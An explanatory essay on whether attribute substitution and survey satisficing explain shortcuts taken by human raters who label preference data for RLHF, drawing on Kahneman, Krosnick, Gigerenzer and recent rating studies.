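# Attribute substitution and survey satisficing as explanations of annotator shortcuts

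## What are preference raters asked to do, and what counts as a shortcut?

Developers tune chatbots partly on human comparisons. A rater reads two answers to the same request and records which is better. Developers collect thousands of these records, called preference labels, and train their models on them. Raters' choices do not always reflect the quality the developers had in mind. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists some known biases in this data: raters tend to favor long answers, certain formatting, and flattery, and to choose based on an answer's first words.

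Two older theories might explain these shortcuts. Attribute substitution, a theory from the psychology of judgment, holds that people who face a hard question often answer an easier, related one, normally without noticing the switch. Herbert Simon introduced satisficing in the 1950s in his work on how people make decisions with limited time and knowledge, and Jon Krosnick applied it to survey respondents in 1991. Respondents who satisfice save effort by settling for a good enough answer instead of finding the best one. The two theories suggest different remedies, though both can sound like laziness. A rater who is saving effort may respond to better pay, while a rater who sincerely believes they have judged accuracy has no reason to do anything differently.

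### The rating task

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), by Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI, describes one of the best-documented rating interfaces, now an old one. About 40 contractors used it to label data for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The published screenshots show a request, such as to summarize a news article, next to one of the model's outputs. The rater scores the output from 1 to 7, then answers a series of yes/no questions, including whether it fails to follow the instruction, gives harmful advice or expresses a moral judgment. After scoring every output, the rater ranks them from best to worst on a second screen. Each request came with four to nine outputs, and the researchers encouraged ties between outputs that seemed about equally good. The top of the screen has a submit button, a skip button, a page counter and a clock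 showing the total time.

The more common format today puts just two responses side by side. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), for example, studied whether chatbots should draw on stored facts about their users by having participants compare answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. One had asked when to set aside time for a presentation due the following afternoon. Response A proposed two work sessions and a rehearsal, at whatever hour the user focuses best, and asked for the exact deadline. Response B proposed similar sessions but put the first at noon, because the system had a note that this user works best then. The participant was told to judge purely on which response "you would prefer to receive as a user" and had five options, from "A much better" through "About the same" to "B much better". They chose "A much better" and left the optional comment box empty.

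The label records only the participant's click, so nobody can tell from it whether they found the noon slot impractical or simply liked the fuller layout of A.

NVIDIA asked much more of its raters. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) collected over 40,000 comparisons from more than 6,400 people, with three to five of them judging each item. The scale had six degrees of preference, no tie, and a separate option for "neither response is valid". Raters explained each choice in a sentence or two. The guidelines also required them to score both responses for correctness, clarity, complexity of language, verbosity and overall helpfulness, and to justify each helpfulness score in at least 50 words. They could search the web to check facts but could not use a language model. The average item had about 2,600 characters of preceding conversation and two responses of about 1,700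 characters each, or roughly a thousand words in total.

Companies still pay for this kind of work. In a passage from the Claude Opus 4.8 system card reproduced by ConductAtlas, a website that catalogs companies' policies, Anthropic describes engaging platform workers for "preference selection". Lambert points out that no one outside the companies knows how much of the training data for leading models comes from people and how much comes from other AI models.

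### From labels to a reward model

People cannot judge every output a chatbot produces during training, so developers use raters' labels to train a second model, the reward model, which scores any response. They then adjust the chatbot to produce responses with higher scores. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

A label says only that one response beat another, so something has to turn wins and losses into scores. The usual tool is a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If the reward model gives response A the score $r_A$ and response B the score $r_B$, then

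$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}.$$

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the difference is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that a rater will choose A 73% of the time. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same prediction, because only the difference counts. The training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's actual choice, which is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B. Training then adjusts the scores to make that choice more likely, and the adjustment is larger when the model gave the choice a lower probability. A ranking of several outputs supplies many such comparisons at once, with six pairs from four outputs and 36 from nine.

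Much of what raters record never reaches the reward model. Ouyang and colleagues dropped ties. Wang and colleagues excluded items from reward-model training when the averaged verdict was zero. Even when raters can choose among eight degrees of preference, developers commonly reduce the answer to a winner and a loser. Both responses may be wrong, in which case the winner is only the less bad one.

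The formula already allows for wavering. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants judged the same pairs again three days later and chose the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. If every pair were equally close and we ignored ties on the second occasion, that rate would roughly correspond to raters favoring one response four times out of five (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68), or a score difference of about 1.4. Such wavering shrinks the estimated gap but leaves the favored response ahead.

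A consistent bias does more damage. If raters regularly choose the more confident of two answers even when it is less accurate, the reward model learns to reward confidence, and the chatbot learns to sound confident. The reward model does not score each reason for a preference separately. Lambert points out in *Lecture 8*, part of a course that accompanies the textbook, that a single number has to reflect helpfulness, honesty, tone, format, length and taste, along with whatever the interface nudged the rater toward.

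### What a label is for

The target attribute is the property that the designers want the rater to judge, such as helpfulness or factual accuracy. A shortcut is an easier way to choose a label, and its result can differ from that judgment. Judging accuracy by confident tone is a shortcut, and so is always picking the response on the left. The label can still be right. Confident answers are often accurate, so a rater who goes by tone will look careful until the confident answer is false.

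Whether a rater has taken a shortcut depends on what the rater was asked to judge, and designers ask for different things. Ouyang and colleagues told the InstructGPT contractors to put helpfulness to the user first when labeling training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. A rater who chose the more helpful and less truthful of two outputs would have been right in the first phase and usually wrong in the second. The evaluation instructions made an exception when that output was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful, and outside high-stakes fields such as medicine. In borderline cases, raters were to choose the output they would "rather receive from a customer assistant", which again lets personal preference affect the judgment.

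Other studies ask raters to judge qualities other than correctness. In *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), six raters judged which of two answers to a coding request better suited a described persona, and were told explicitly that correctness was not the criterion. The task therefore included attending to tone, which would be a mistake in a test of accuracy. In *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026), 100 university students answered two questions about each pair on the same page. They chose which answer looked more like the work of a real user of the platform and which one they would like or endorse, so the same choice could be correct for the first question and wrong for the second.

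Whether "I liked it more" is a good reason for a rating depends on what the designers need the rater's judgment for, as well as on how the instruction is worded. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three purposes. Under extension, raters stand in for the designers and apply the designers' judgment to cases they have no time for themselves. Under evidence, raters help to establish something independent of the designers, which may be a plain fact or what some community thinks. Under authority, raters have a right to settle the matter, and their choice counts because of who they are.

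| Purpose of the label | A question that fits it | What makes a label correct | "I liked it more" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | Which response best fits company policy? | The designers would have chosen the same | An error, unless the designers share the taste |
| Evidence about a fact | Given what you know, is this output true? | The fact | The wrong ground, though the label may be right by luck |
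| Evidence about a community's views | Would most people find this offensive? | The community's actual views | One usable data point, if the rater is typical |
| Authority | Which response do you prefer? | The rater's own choice settles it | The correct answer |

Coyne reads InstructGPT as a case of extension. The researchers' statement that they were aligning the model "to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study" supports this reading. They also screened prospective contractors partly for agreement with their own rankings. A contractor who chose the output they enjoyed more therefore made a mistake whenever an OpenAI researcher would have chosen the other one.

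Anthropic's early work let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit, and Coyne classifies their judgments as evidence. That classification seems less secure, because letting people decide what a word means looks a lot like giving them authority over it. But on Coyne's account, raters have authority only as a random or representative group, and probably only if the designers have agreed to be bound by the result. Coyne's reading is supported by how Anthropic picked its workers, which was mainly for the sophistication and variety of their dialogues and not to represent the public.

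By that standard, most paid raters have no authority, so "I liked it more" will seldom be correct on that ground. It can still be correct if the study is meant to find out what users like. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* had that aim, and its participants judged answers to their own questions, so choosing the answer they liked more was not a shortcut.

The purpose also determines what a disagreement between raters means. The InstructGPT contractors who labeled training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. If their job was to reproduce the designers' judgment, then when two of them disagreed about which output was better, at least one was wrong, whereas both could have been right if they had been representing a divided public.

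Raters can also miss the target without taking a shortcut. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, observe that "helpful" may mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. A rater who carefully judges emotional support when the designers meant information has saved no effort. The label is as wrong as one produced by a shortcut, but the remedy is a clearer question. Coyne suspects such confusion is common, because an instruction to make sure outputs are "helpful, truthful, and harmless" does not specify whether raters should go by company policy, community standards or their own sense of the words.

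### Rating compared with answering a survey

Krosnick's version of satisficing is a theory about questionnaires, so it matters how much a rating task resembles one. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024), in *Position: Insights from Survey Methodology can Improve Training Data*, argue that the two are similar enough for AI developers to learn from survey research. On screen they look similar, with some material, a question and a fixed set of answers. The questions in both can be about facts (is there a bicycle in this photo?) or opinions (which of these responses is most helpful?).

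Rating tasks differ considerably from surveys, though. Survey respondents answer many different questions and finish when the questions run out, while raters answer much the same question about new material, often until they decide to stop. Survey questions are mostly about the respondent, whereas raters usually judge something outside themselves, so their answers can more often be factually wrong. Pollsters use the answers to estimate a proportion, such as the share of adults without health insurance, but developers use ratings to find patterns that predict labels for responses no one has rated. A habit that many raters share will therefore affect far more than the items they saw.

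These differences could make survey findings apply more or less strongly to raters. Repetition lets a rater settle into a routine, but Eckman and colleagues suggest that practice may make people more accurate and conscientious, or boredom may make them careless. The work also differs, since someone answering a survey question about their last visit to the doctor has to search their memory, while a rater has to read two long responses and, if accuracy is the target, look things up.

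Some raters are paid per task, which gives them a reason to hurry. Business Insider's *Inside the Unseen Operation to Turbocharge Claude Code* reported that about 1,000 software engineers were giving feedback on Anthropic's coding tool through the contractor Snorkel AI, and two of them said they earned $280 per task. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* paid its participants $14 an hour for a task of roughly half an hour. If that was a fixed payment of $7, anyone who finished in 20 minutes made $21 an hour and had the same reason to hurry. A true hourly wage would remove that reason, but the reading would be just as tedious.

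## What is attribute substitution, and how was it shown?

In the early 1970s the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed that people judge probabilities with a few mental shortcuts, which they called heuristics. People may judge how common an event is by how easily examples come to mind (availability), or guess a stranger's job by whom the stranger resembles (representativeness). Their best-known article, from 1974, described three heuristics separately but never defined the term. Kahneman and Frederick supplied a general definition in *Representativeness Revisited* (2002). People use a heuristic when they judge a target attribute "by substituting a related heuristic attribute that comes more readily to mind", as Kahneman put it in his Nobel Prize lecture, *Maps of Bounded Rationality* (2002).

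The heuristic attribute is the property that a person actually judges. In one of Kahneman's examples, respondents are asked what proportion of long-distance relationships break up within a year, and they may answer as if asked whether quick breakups come readily to mind. Similarly, a rater asked to judge factual accuracy could judge how confident the text sounds instead.

### How one attribute replaces another

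Substitution starts with a target attribute that is hard to access, which in Kahneman's sense means that it does not come to mind easily. People can judge the height of a tower of blocks at a glance, but they have to count and multiply to find the area the blocks would cover if laid side by side. Researchers can test such differences because people should take longer to judge a less accessible attribute and do worse at it while holding a string of digits in memory. The breakup rate of long-distance couples is about as hard to access as the area of the blocks.

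A related attribute comes to mind with little or no effort. People automatically register some properties of whatever they encounter. Kahneman's list of these "natural assessments" includes size, distance, similarity, surprisingness, whether a thing feels good or bad, and how easily a thought comes to mind. Other attributes are accessible only temporarily, because the person has just been thinking about them.

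The person then converts the impression to the scale of the original question. For example, someone who immediately remembers three friends' breakups may feel that this is a lot and answer 60%.

Finally, the person accepts the answer with too little checking. Kahneman divides thinking into fast, automatic operations (System 1) and slow, effortful ones (System 2). System 2 monitors what System 1 produces, but in his view it does so laxly. Frederick gave students a puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The first price that comes to mind for the ball is 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The correct answer is 5 cents. Although checking takes only a few seconds, 47 of 93 Princeton students and 164 of 293 University of Michigan students got it wrong.

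Kahneman calls attribute substitution "a silent process" and compares it to an optical illusion in which two horses, drawn at the same size in a scene with depth, look different in size. When asked about the horses' size on the page, viewers instead report their impression of the horses' size in the scene. They understand the question but do not notice that they have answered a different one. Painters and experienced photographers do better, presumably because practice has made size on the page more accessible to them.

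The definition leaves out anchoring, one of the three heuristics described in 1974, in which people who have just seen an arbitrary number give estimates closer to it. The number makes one value of the target attribute more accessible, but does not replace that attribute with another. A rater who gives a response a 6 for helpfulness because they gave the previous one a 6 may be anchoring. They are still judging helpfulness, though less accurately.

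### Tom W. and Linda

Researchers see only a person's answer, so it is hard to prove that the person silently answered an easier question. Kahneman and Frederick's heuristic elicitation design addresses this by asking other people the easier question directly. One group judges the target attribute and a separate group judges the suspected heuristic attribute. Where possible, another group judges the evidence that ought to matter. If the target judgments match the heuristic judgments and do not reflect the evidence, substitution is a good explanation.

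Kahneman and Tversky had published such an experiment in 1973. It used a short sketch of a fictional graduate student, Tom W., who was described as intelligent but uncreative, orderly, given to corny puns and science fiction, and not much interested in other people. One group ranked nine fields of graduate study by how closely Tom resembled a typical student in each. Another estimated the fields' relative sizes, or base rates. A third group, made up of graduate students in psychology, was told that a psychologist had written the sketch when Tom was in high school, using personality tests of dubious validity. They then ranked the fields by how likely Tom was to be in each.

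That last detail matters because of what probability theory requires here:

$$P(\text{field} \mid \text{sketch}) \propto P(\text{sketch} \mid \text{field}) \times P(\text{field}).$$

The final term is the base rate. The term before it is the chance that a student in that field would get such a sketch, and resemblance is a legitimate guide to that chance. Suppose the humanities have ten times as many students as library science. Library science is the better guess only if the sketch is more than ten times as probable for a library science student as for a humanities student. An uninformative sketch is equally probable for students in every field, so the ranking of fields by likelihood should follow the base rates.

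Kahneman and Tversky had written the sketch to fit the smaller fields, and the correlation between resemblance and estimated base rates was −.65. If the psychology students had relied only on those base rates, their likelihood rankings would also have correlated −.65 with resemblance. The actual correlation was .97. Although these students knew about base rates, hardly any of them used that knowledge.

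The .97 correlation is based on group averages for nine fields, and averages can overstate how well a theory describes individuals. If half the students had ranked purely by resemblance and half at random, the average ranks would still have correlated almost perfectly with resemblance, but they would have ranged from about 3 to 7 instead of from 1 to 9. Kahneman points out that the averages actually varied widely, which indicates that respondents largely agreed with one another. This resolves most of the concern, though it does not give the correlation for any single person.

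The other famous case is Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright, majored in philosophy, and as a student cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. Some respondents ranked eight statements about her present life by how well each fitted her, and others ranked them by how probable each was. The statements included "Linda is a bank teller" and "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement." Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the longer statement cannot be more probable, and the experiment needed no group to estimate base rates. Yet 89% of those who judged probability ranked the longer statement higher, as did 85% of those who judged resemblance. The two groups' average rankings of all eight statements correlated .99.

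When respondents compared only those two statements, people with statistical training made far fewer errors, while most untrained people still got it wrong. Training seems to help when something in the task reminds people of the relevant rule. It did little for the psychology students, who ranked nine fields without such a reminder.

In a further study with the same design, people's estimates of the home team's chances in 20 basketball games correlated .99 with their ratings of the teams' relative strength. This is weaker evidence of substitution than the high correlation suggests, because relative strength is an excellent reason to expect a team to win, and Kahneman grants that respondents could reasonably take the question to be about it. The design provides the strongest evidence when the two attributes support opposite answers, as they did for Tom W.

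### Happiness and dating

The Tom W. and Linda problems both concern probability, where a mathematical rule can expose an error. Kahneman and Frederick applied their definition much more widely. In their view, there is no finite list of heuristic attributes, and whatever has just been on a person's mind can serve as one. They illustrated this with a survey that Fritz Strack, Leonard Martin and Norbert Schwarz published in 1988. When college students rated their overall happiness with life before reporting how many dates they had been on in the previous month, the answers had almost no correlation. When the dating question came first, the correlation was .66.

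Kahneman argues that the dating question evokes a feeling about one's love life, which is still present when respondents reach the question about happiness. He adds that the true correlation must be stronger than .66, because measurement error weakens any observed correlation. A similar experiment led people to judge their well-being by their marriage. Because both experiments succeeded, he concluded that people often improvise such substitutions.

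The result also fits a milder explanation. Strack and colleagues (1987), in *The Context Paradox in Attitude Surveys*, observed that a general question about happiness does not specify which information is relevant, so respondents may draw on whatever relevant information is most accessible. Students could have answered the happiness question itself, but badly, by considering work, health, friends and dating and giving dating too much weight. This would raise the correlation, as would answering a question about their love life instead. In a passage that Econlib reproduces, Kahneman and other co-authors later gave the milder explanation of the same study, saying that the dating question made that side of life salient and led students to exaggerate its importance.

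The effect may also not be very general. According to Replication Index, a blog critical of much psychological research, other researchers who varied the order of questions about life satisfaction found much weaker effects, often not statistically reliable. The blog cites a 2005 meta-analysis by Ulrich Schimmack and Shigehiro Oishi. Schimmack writes the blog, so this is one side of a dispute, but a meta-analysis of many studies should count for more than a single correlation. It weakens the claim that a preceding question can readily turn almost anything into a heuristic attribute, though it doesn't affect the Tom W. and Linda findings.

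### Feelings as a heuristic attribute

One heuristic attribute, a feeling of good or bad, needs no earlier question to prompt it. Kahneman holds that every stimulus evokes some such feeling, not always consciously, and that people use it to answer many other questions. Paul Slovic and colleagues named this the affect heuristic, and Kahneman called it probably the most important development in the study of judgment heuristics in decades. For example, people who like a technology tend to judge its risks low and its benefits high, and people who dislike it do the reverse. Useful technologies are not necessarily safe, so the pattern suggests that people base both judgments on a single feeling.

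If people answer hard questions by substituting easier ones, their answers to different questions about the same thing should be correlated. Kahneman and Ilana Ritov had people evaluate 37 public causes by their importance, by how much they would donate, by whether they favored political action, and by the moral satisfaction of contributing. All four measures ranked the causes very similarly. Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade (1999) argued that people have attitudes rather than economic preferences, and that these attitudes have an emotional valuation at their core. On this view, the sum someone offers to save a species is a feeling expressed in dollars. In other work, Kahneman and colleagues interpreted jurors' awards of punitive damages as outrage expressed in dollars.

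The study of causes is not decisive by itself, because people who reason carefully would also give more to causes they consider important. The rankings should therefore be fairly similar with or without the heuristic. Likewise, a rater may give one response similar scores for correctness, clarity and helpfulness without using a heuristic, since good responses are often good in several ways at once.

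### Did respondents read the question differently?

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has long argued that many supposed errors of judgment are not errors. In *On Narrow Norms and Vague Heuristics* (1996), he argues that sound reasoning about Linda begins with working out what the question means. In ordinary English, "probable" can mean plausible or seemingly true. "And" rarely works as it does in logic. In studies he cites, some 20 to 50% of participants took "Linda is a bank teller" to imply that she is not a feminist, and 10 to 20% took the longer statement to mean that if she is a bank teller, she is a feminist. People who read the statements in these ways can judge the longer one more probable without making a mistake. He also objects to holding people to the laws of probability for a single event, since some statisticians apply those laws only to repeated events.

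The point about single events concerns whether respondents made an error, not whether they substituted, since a person can judge resemblance in place of probability and still be right. Differences in meaning are a more serious problem for the substitution account. If respondents took "likely" to mean "fitting the description", they judged resemblance because they thought the question asked for it, and no substitution took place.

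Kahneman replies that educated people surely do not think probability is exactly the same as similarity, and that viewers of the two horses can certainly tell the size of a picture from the size of an animal. He adds that people who notice the discrepancy change or drop their answer, which would be odd if they had answered the question as they understood it.

Experiments have not settled the matter. Errors on the Linda problem fall from about 85% to 20% or less when respondents estimate frequencies, such as how many out of a hundred women like Linda are bank tellers. Gigerenzer takes this as evidence that the form of the question matters enormously. In *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions*, Kahneman and Tversky (1996) countered that judgments of frequency also have large, systematic biases. They could also point to a version that avoided the word "probable" by having people bet on a game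 of dice, in which people still often preferred the less probable combination. According to Gigerenzer, that error also largely disappears when people estimate frequencies.

The results of the betting version are hard to explain entirely by how people interpret the word "probability". The frequency results are compatible with substitution, because asking for a count of women may remind people that the feminist bank tellers are among the bank tellers. But the semantic objection is serious when the target is vaguer than probability, and "helpful" is much vaguer.

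### Is the theory too vague?

Gigerenzer also argues that heuristics such as representativeness "explain too little and too much". They explain too little because nobody has specified when they operate or what steps they consist of. They explain too much because a researcher can fit one of them to almost any result afterward. For example, a researcher can attribute neglect of base rates to representativeness, and too much reliance on them to anchoring on the base rate and adjusting too little.

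The 2002 definition fixes part of this problem. Anchoring is no longer a case of attribute substitution, so researchers cannot use the theory to explain both results. The elicitation design also requires them to name the heuristic attribute and have other people judge it. For Tom W., the prediction was a positive correlation where base rates implied −.65, and it could easily have failed. Kahneman and Tversky had defended representativeness similarly, arguing that researchers need not define it beforehand because they can measure it. Gigerenzer accepted this as a starting point but not after 25 years.

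The theory still does little to predict which attribute people will substitute. Kahneman concedes that no general theory of accessibility exists and expects none soon. He relies instead on known regularities about when people catch their errors. They do so less often under time pressure, while doing another task, at a time of day that doesn't suit them and, surprisingly, in a good mood. They reason statistically more often about games of chance than about personalities, and use base rates more when told to think like statisticians. These regularities make the theory testable, but mainly when a researcher has already chosen the attribute. A researcher who can consider any attribute and searches long enough will find one that correlates with the answers.

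### Do people sense the switch?

In Kahneman's account, people answer the wrong question with high confidence. In *Bats, balls, and substitution sensitivity: cognitive misers are no happy fools* (2013), Wim De Neys and two colleagues tested whether people really notice nothing wrong. They compared the bat-and-ball puzzle with a version that has the same structure but no tempting wrong answer, because it states the price of the more expensive item. People who answer 10 cents to the puzzle behave as if the bat cost $1 and subtract, which is the same kind of subtraction they correctly do in the other version. If they noticed nothing wrong, they should be equally confident in both answers, but they were less confident in the wrong one.

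People therefore seem to sense some conflict. But they can feel less sure without knowing why, and most who felt less sure evidently did not use that doubt to find the right answer. The result also comes from arithmetic, where anyone can check the answer by adding the two prices. Kahneman suggested that people who judge probability by resemblance may have even less reason to question their answer than people solving the bat-and-ball puzzle. It is still unclear whether people who judge by resemblance, or by tone, feel the same doubt. "Normally without noticing" seems a fair description if it means that people do not know they have changed the question, but too strong if it means that they feel no doubt at all.

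### Substitution as a way of saving effort

Shah and Oppenheimer (2008), in *Heuristics Made Easy*, complain that researchers have used "heuristic" for so many things that the word has lost its meaning, and propose to define heuristics by the effort they save. Their benchmark is a laborious procedure called the weighted additive rule. To choose between two cars, say, a buyer would list every relevant consideration (Shah and Oppenheimer say "cue"), find each car's value on each, decide how much each should count, and add up

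$$V = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n,$$

where each $x$ is the car's value on one consideration and each $w$ its weight. The buyer would then compare the totals. People can save effort at any of these points: by examining fewer cues, using cues that are easier to retrieve, simplifying the weights, combining less information, or considering fewer options.

Attribute substitution saves effort in two of these ways, because people rely on few cues, sometimes just one, and on cues that come to mind easily. Simon's satisficing saves the work of combining information into a total. For example, a buyer takes the first car that is good enough on every count instead of working out an overall score for each car.

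Shah and Oppenheimer argue that, under this framework, a researcher who wants to show substitution must establish that the replacement question is easier and that it alone drives the answer. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein had attributed a range of moral judgments to attribute substitution, including the tendency to punish betrayals of trust. About two-thirds of participants did punish them, but nobody had checked whether "is this a betrayal?" is easier to answer than "is this wrong?", or whether people had answered the first question in place of the second. Another proposed case is that people mistake a pleasant feeling about a face for familiarity, but pleasantness accounted for only a modest part of the variation in familiarity ratings.

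By that standard the dating study also falls short, since a correlation of .66 accounts for about 44% of the variation in happiness (0.66² ≈ 0.44), though measurement error would hide some of the link. The higher figure of .97 for Tom W. is not comparable, because it comes from group averages, in which individual differences mostly cancel out. Requiring a single cue may also be too strict. Kahneman expects people who catch a problem to adjust their first impression more often than they discard it, and an adjusted answer would depend partly on other things. That is reasonable as psychology, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because a weak correlation can then count as substitution followed by correction.

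Shah and Oppenheimer do not assume that people save effort deliberately or knowingly. A rater who judges accuracy by tone does much less fact-checking but may believe they have done the job properly, so evidence that raters save effort does not by itself rule out substitution.

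## What is survey satisficing, and how strong is its evidence?

In Simon's version of satisficing, a buyer takes the first car that is good enough and then has to live with that choice. Krosnick's theory is about survey respondents, who lose nothing by answering carelessly and only have to give answers that seem reasonable to the interviewer.

An early version of the theory appears in *Satisficing* (1987), by Krosnick and Alwin. They point out that surveys ask people to count last year's visits to the doctor, give thoughtful opinions on one political controversy after another, and sum up life's ups and downs as one point on a scale. Some respondents want to help or enjoy expressing themselves, but many probably tire of these tasks early in the interview. In *Response Strategies for Coping with the Cognitive Demands of Attitude Measures* (1991), Krosnick distinguished two forms of satisficing.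 In the weak form, respondents search their memory and combine what they find, but incompletely or with a bias. In the strong form, they skip both steps.

### One question, three levels of effort

Survey researchers commonly divide answering a question into four steps. Respondents interpret the question, recall relevant beliefs and feelings, combine these into a judgment, and report it by choosing one of the available answers (Tourangeau and Rasinski, 1988, *Cognitive Processes Underlying Context Effects in Attitude Measurement*).

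The 1980 General Social Survey, a national interview survey of American adults, included a question that shows the difference effort can make. Interviewers gave respondents a card listing 13 qualities a child might have, such as good manners, honesty, and being neat and clean. Respondents said how important each one was, from "extremely important" to "not important at all". Three imaginary people might reach their answers about "neat and clean" like this:

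| Step | Optimizing | Weak satisficing | Strong satisficing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpret | Considers whether it means washing, tidying up or both | Takes the first meaning that comes to mind | Notices that the list is about good qualities |
| Recall | Thinks of several children and of their own upbringing | Thinks of one messy nephew | Recalls nothing |
| Integrate | Weighs neatness against the other qualities | Goes by the nephew | Forms no judgment |
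| Report | Decides between "very" and "fairly" important | Takes the first label that seems about right | Says "extremely important" for all 13 |

*Survey Research* (Krosnick, 1999) treats optimizing and strong satisficing as the two ends of a continuum, so most careless answers will fall between them.

The person who relies on the nephew closely resembles Kahneman's respondent who estimates the breakup rate of long-distance couples from a few friends. Tourangeau and Rasinski describe recall in general as a sample of one's beliefs that overrepresents the most accessible ones. Weak satisficing and attribute substitution can therefore produce the same answer from the same memory. In Krosnick's account of weak satisficing, though, the respondent could have recalled more but didn't make the effort.

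### What makes people satisfice

Krosnick attributes satisficing to task difficulty, low ability and low motivation. A task can be difficult because the question is hard to interpret, the facts are hard to remember, the interviewer reads fast or something distracts the respondent. Respondents have more ability if they are good at complex thinking, have often thought about the topic or already have a judgment about it. They have more motivation if they like thinking, care about the topic, believe the survey is useful and are not yet tired.

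He expected these causes to multiply one another's effects. Roberts, Gilbert and colleagues (2019), in *Satisficing in Surveys*, give his 1991 formula as

$$P(\text{satisficing}) = \frac{a_1(\text{task difficulty})}{a_2(\text{ability}) \times a_3(\text{motivation})},$$

where $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$ are weights. It works better as a sketch than as a model. The fraction can exceed 1, which no probability can. If the weights are simple multipliers, they also collapse into a single number, $a_1/(a_2a_3)$, so they cannot make one cause count for more than another.

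The one substantive claim in the formula is that each cause matters more when the others are unfavorable. If a question becomes twice as difficult, a keen respondent's chance of satisficing might rise by 5 percentage points, from 5% to 10%, while a bored respondent's might rise by 20 points, from 20% to 40%.

Roberts and colleagues reviewed 141 articles published between 1987 and 2015 that compared answer quality across groups or conditions. Of the 64 that looked at more than one cause, only half reported a statistically significant interaction, meaning that the effect of one cause depended on another. They regard this as a potential challenge to the theory. The challenge may be smaller than it seems, because in the formula difficulty multiplies everyone's chance of satisficing by the same factor. Researchers often analyze yes-or-no outcomes on a logarithmic scale, where multiplying by a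 constant becomes adding a constant. If satisficing is rare, data that fit the formula perfectly could show almost no interaction on that scale.

The three causes had more support when tested separately. Difficulty had a significant effect in 58 of the 78 articles that examined it, motivation in 39 of 57 and ability in 39 of 64. In *Heaping at Round Numbers on Financial Questions*, Gideon, Helppie-McFall and Hsu (2017) found that respondents rounded sums of money more often when they were low in ability or motivation and when the question was harder, and less often when they consulted their records. However, someone without a bank statement may round because they don't know the exact figure, in which case a round number is an honest answer.

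The causes are also hard to separate. When two of the reviewers independently coded the same articles, they agreed only 67% of the time on whether an article had examined motivation. Difficulty may itself reduce motivation, an effect that has received little attention according to *Presidential Address. Far From Ordinary Questions* (*Public Opinion Quarterly*, 2020). Researchers usually measure ability by education, but less educated respondents may also know less about the topic or feel more inclined to defer to the interviewer, so a difference between education groups is weak evidence about effort.

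### Taking the first acceptable option

In Krosnick's explanation of order effects, respondents reading a written list start at the top and look more for reasons to choose each option than for reasons to reject it. Since survey writers mostly offer reasonable options, respondents soon find one they can accept. A weak satisficer stops there, or reads on while thinking less about each later option. This makes respondents more likely to choose options near the top, which is called a primacy effect.

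The prediction reverses when an interviewer reads the list aloud. Respondents should then favor options at the end, which is called a recency effect. Each new option interrupts their thinking about the previous one, so only the last is followed by a pause to think, and it is also the freshest in memory.

The evidence fits this well. Earlier studies had seemed contradictory because some found primacy effects, some found recency effects and some found neither. Krosnick separated the studies by whether respondents read or heard the options. In studies of such lists, every order effect was a primacy effect when respondents read the options, and nearly every one was a recency effect when they heard them. The effects were mostly stronger among people with weaker cognitive skills, and one study found them stronger for harder questions and tired respondents. In another study, a strong recency effect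 disappeared when earlier questions had got people thinking about the topic.

Recency effects don't necessarily show that respondents are saving effort, because a person who tries hard but forgets the first option will also choose a later one. Limited memory, like satisficing, would make these effects stronger among people with weaker cognitive skills and on harder questions. Holbrook, Krosnick and colleagues found that where interviewers pause, between and within sentences, helps explain why some types of questions are especially prone to recency effects. Primacy effects in written lists are better evidence of saved effort, because respondents can look back at the page.

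Rating scales also have order effects. Many people find several neighboring points on a scale acceptable, and a satisficer may choose the first of these. According to *Effects of Stem and Response Order on Response Patterns in Satisfaction Ratings*, most studies of two-sided scales find that order matters for at least some items, though several find no effect. When order does matter, ratings are more positive if the positive end comes first.

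Keusch and Yan (2018), in *Is Satisficing Responsible for Response Order Effects in Rating Scale Questions?*, tested the explanation directly with data from five experiments. The direction of the scale affected the answers of people who rushed through the survey more than those of people who did not. It also affected the answers of respondents at low risk of satisficing, so satisficing seems to enlarge the effect but not to be its only cause. Anchoring may account for some of the rest, since people who start from the first point on a scale may move too little from it.

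### Agreeing with everything

Acquiescence is the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content. People who try to evaluate a statement usually begin by looking for reasons to agree, and a weak satisficer may tire before reaching the reasons to disagree. A strong satisficer agrees without evaluating the statement, because agreeing is polite.

The tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content is well established. Krosnick reports that, on average across seven studies, 22% of people agreed with both a statement and its reversal, while only 10% disagreed with both. In more than 40 studies that used pairs of opposite statements, such as "I enjoy socializing" and "I don't enjoy socializing", answers to the two should have had a strong negative correlation, but the average was only −.22. Krosnick puts the overall effect at about 10 percentage points.

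The cause of acquiescence is much less settled. Psychologists have mostly explained it by personality, since some people are agreeable in everything they do. Sociologists have explained it as deference to researchers and interviewers of higher social status. The tendency is fairly stable, with a correlation of about .75 between measurements a month apart and .67 after four months, though only .35 after four years. This stability suggests a disposition, although lasting differences in cognitive ability could also produce it. As for deference, about half the studies find more acquiescence among people of lower status and half do not.

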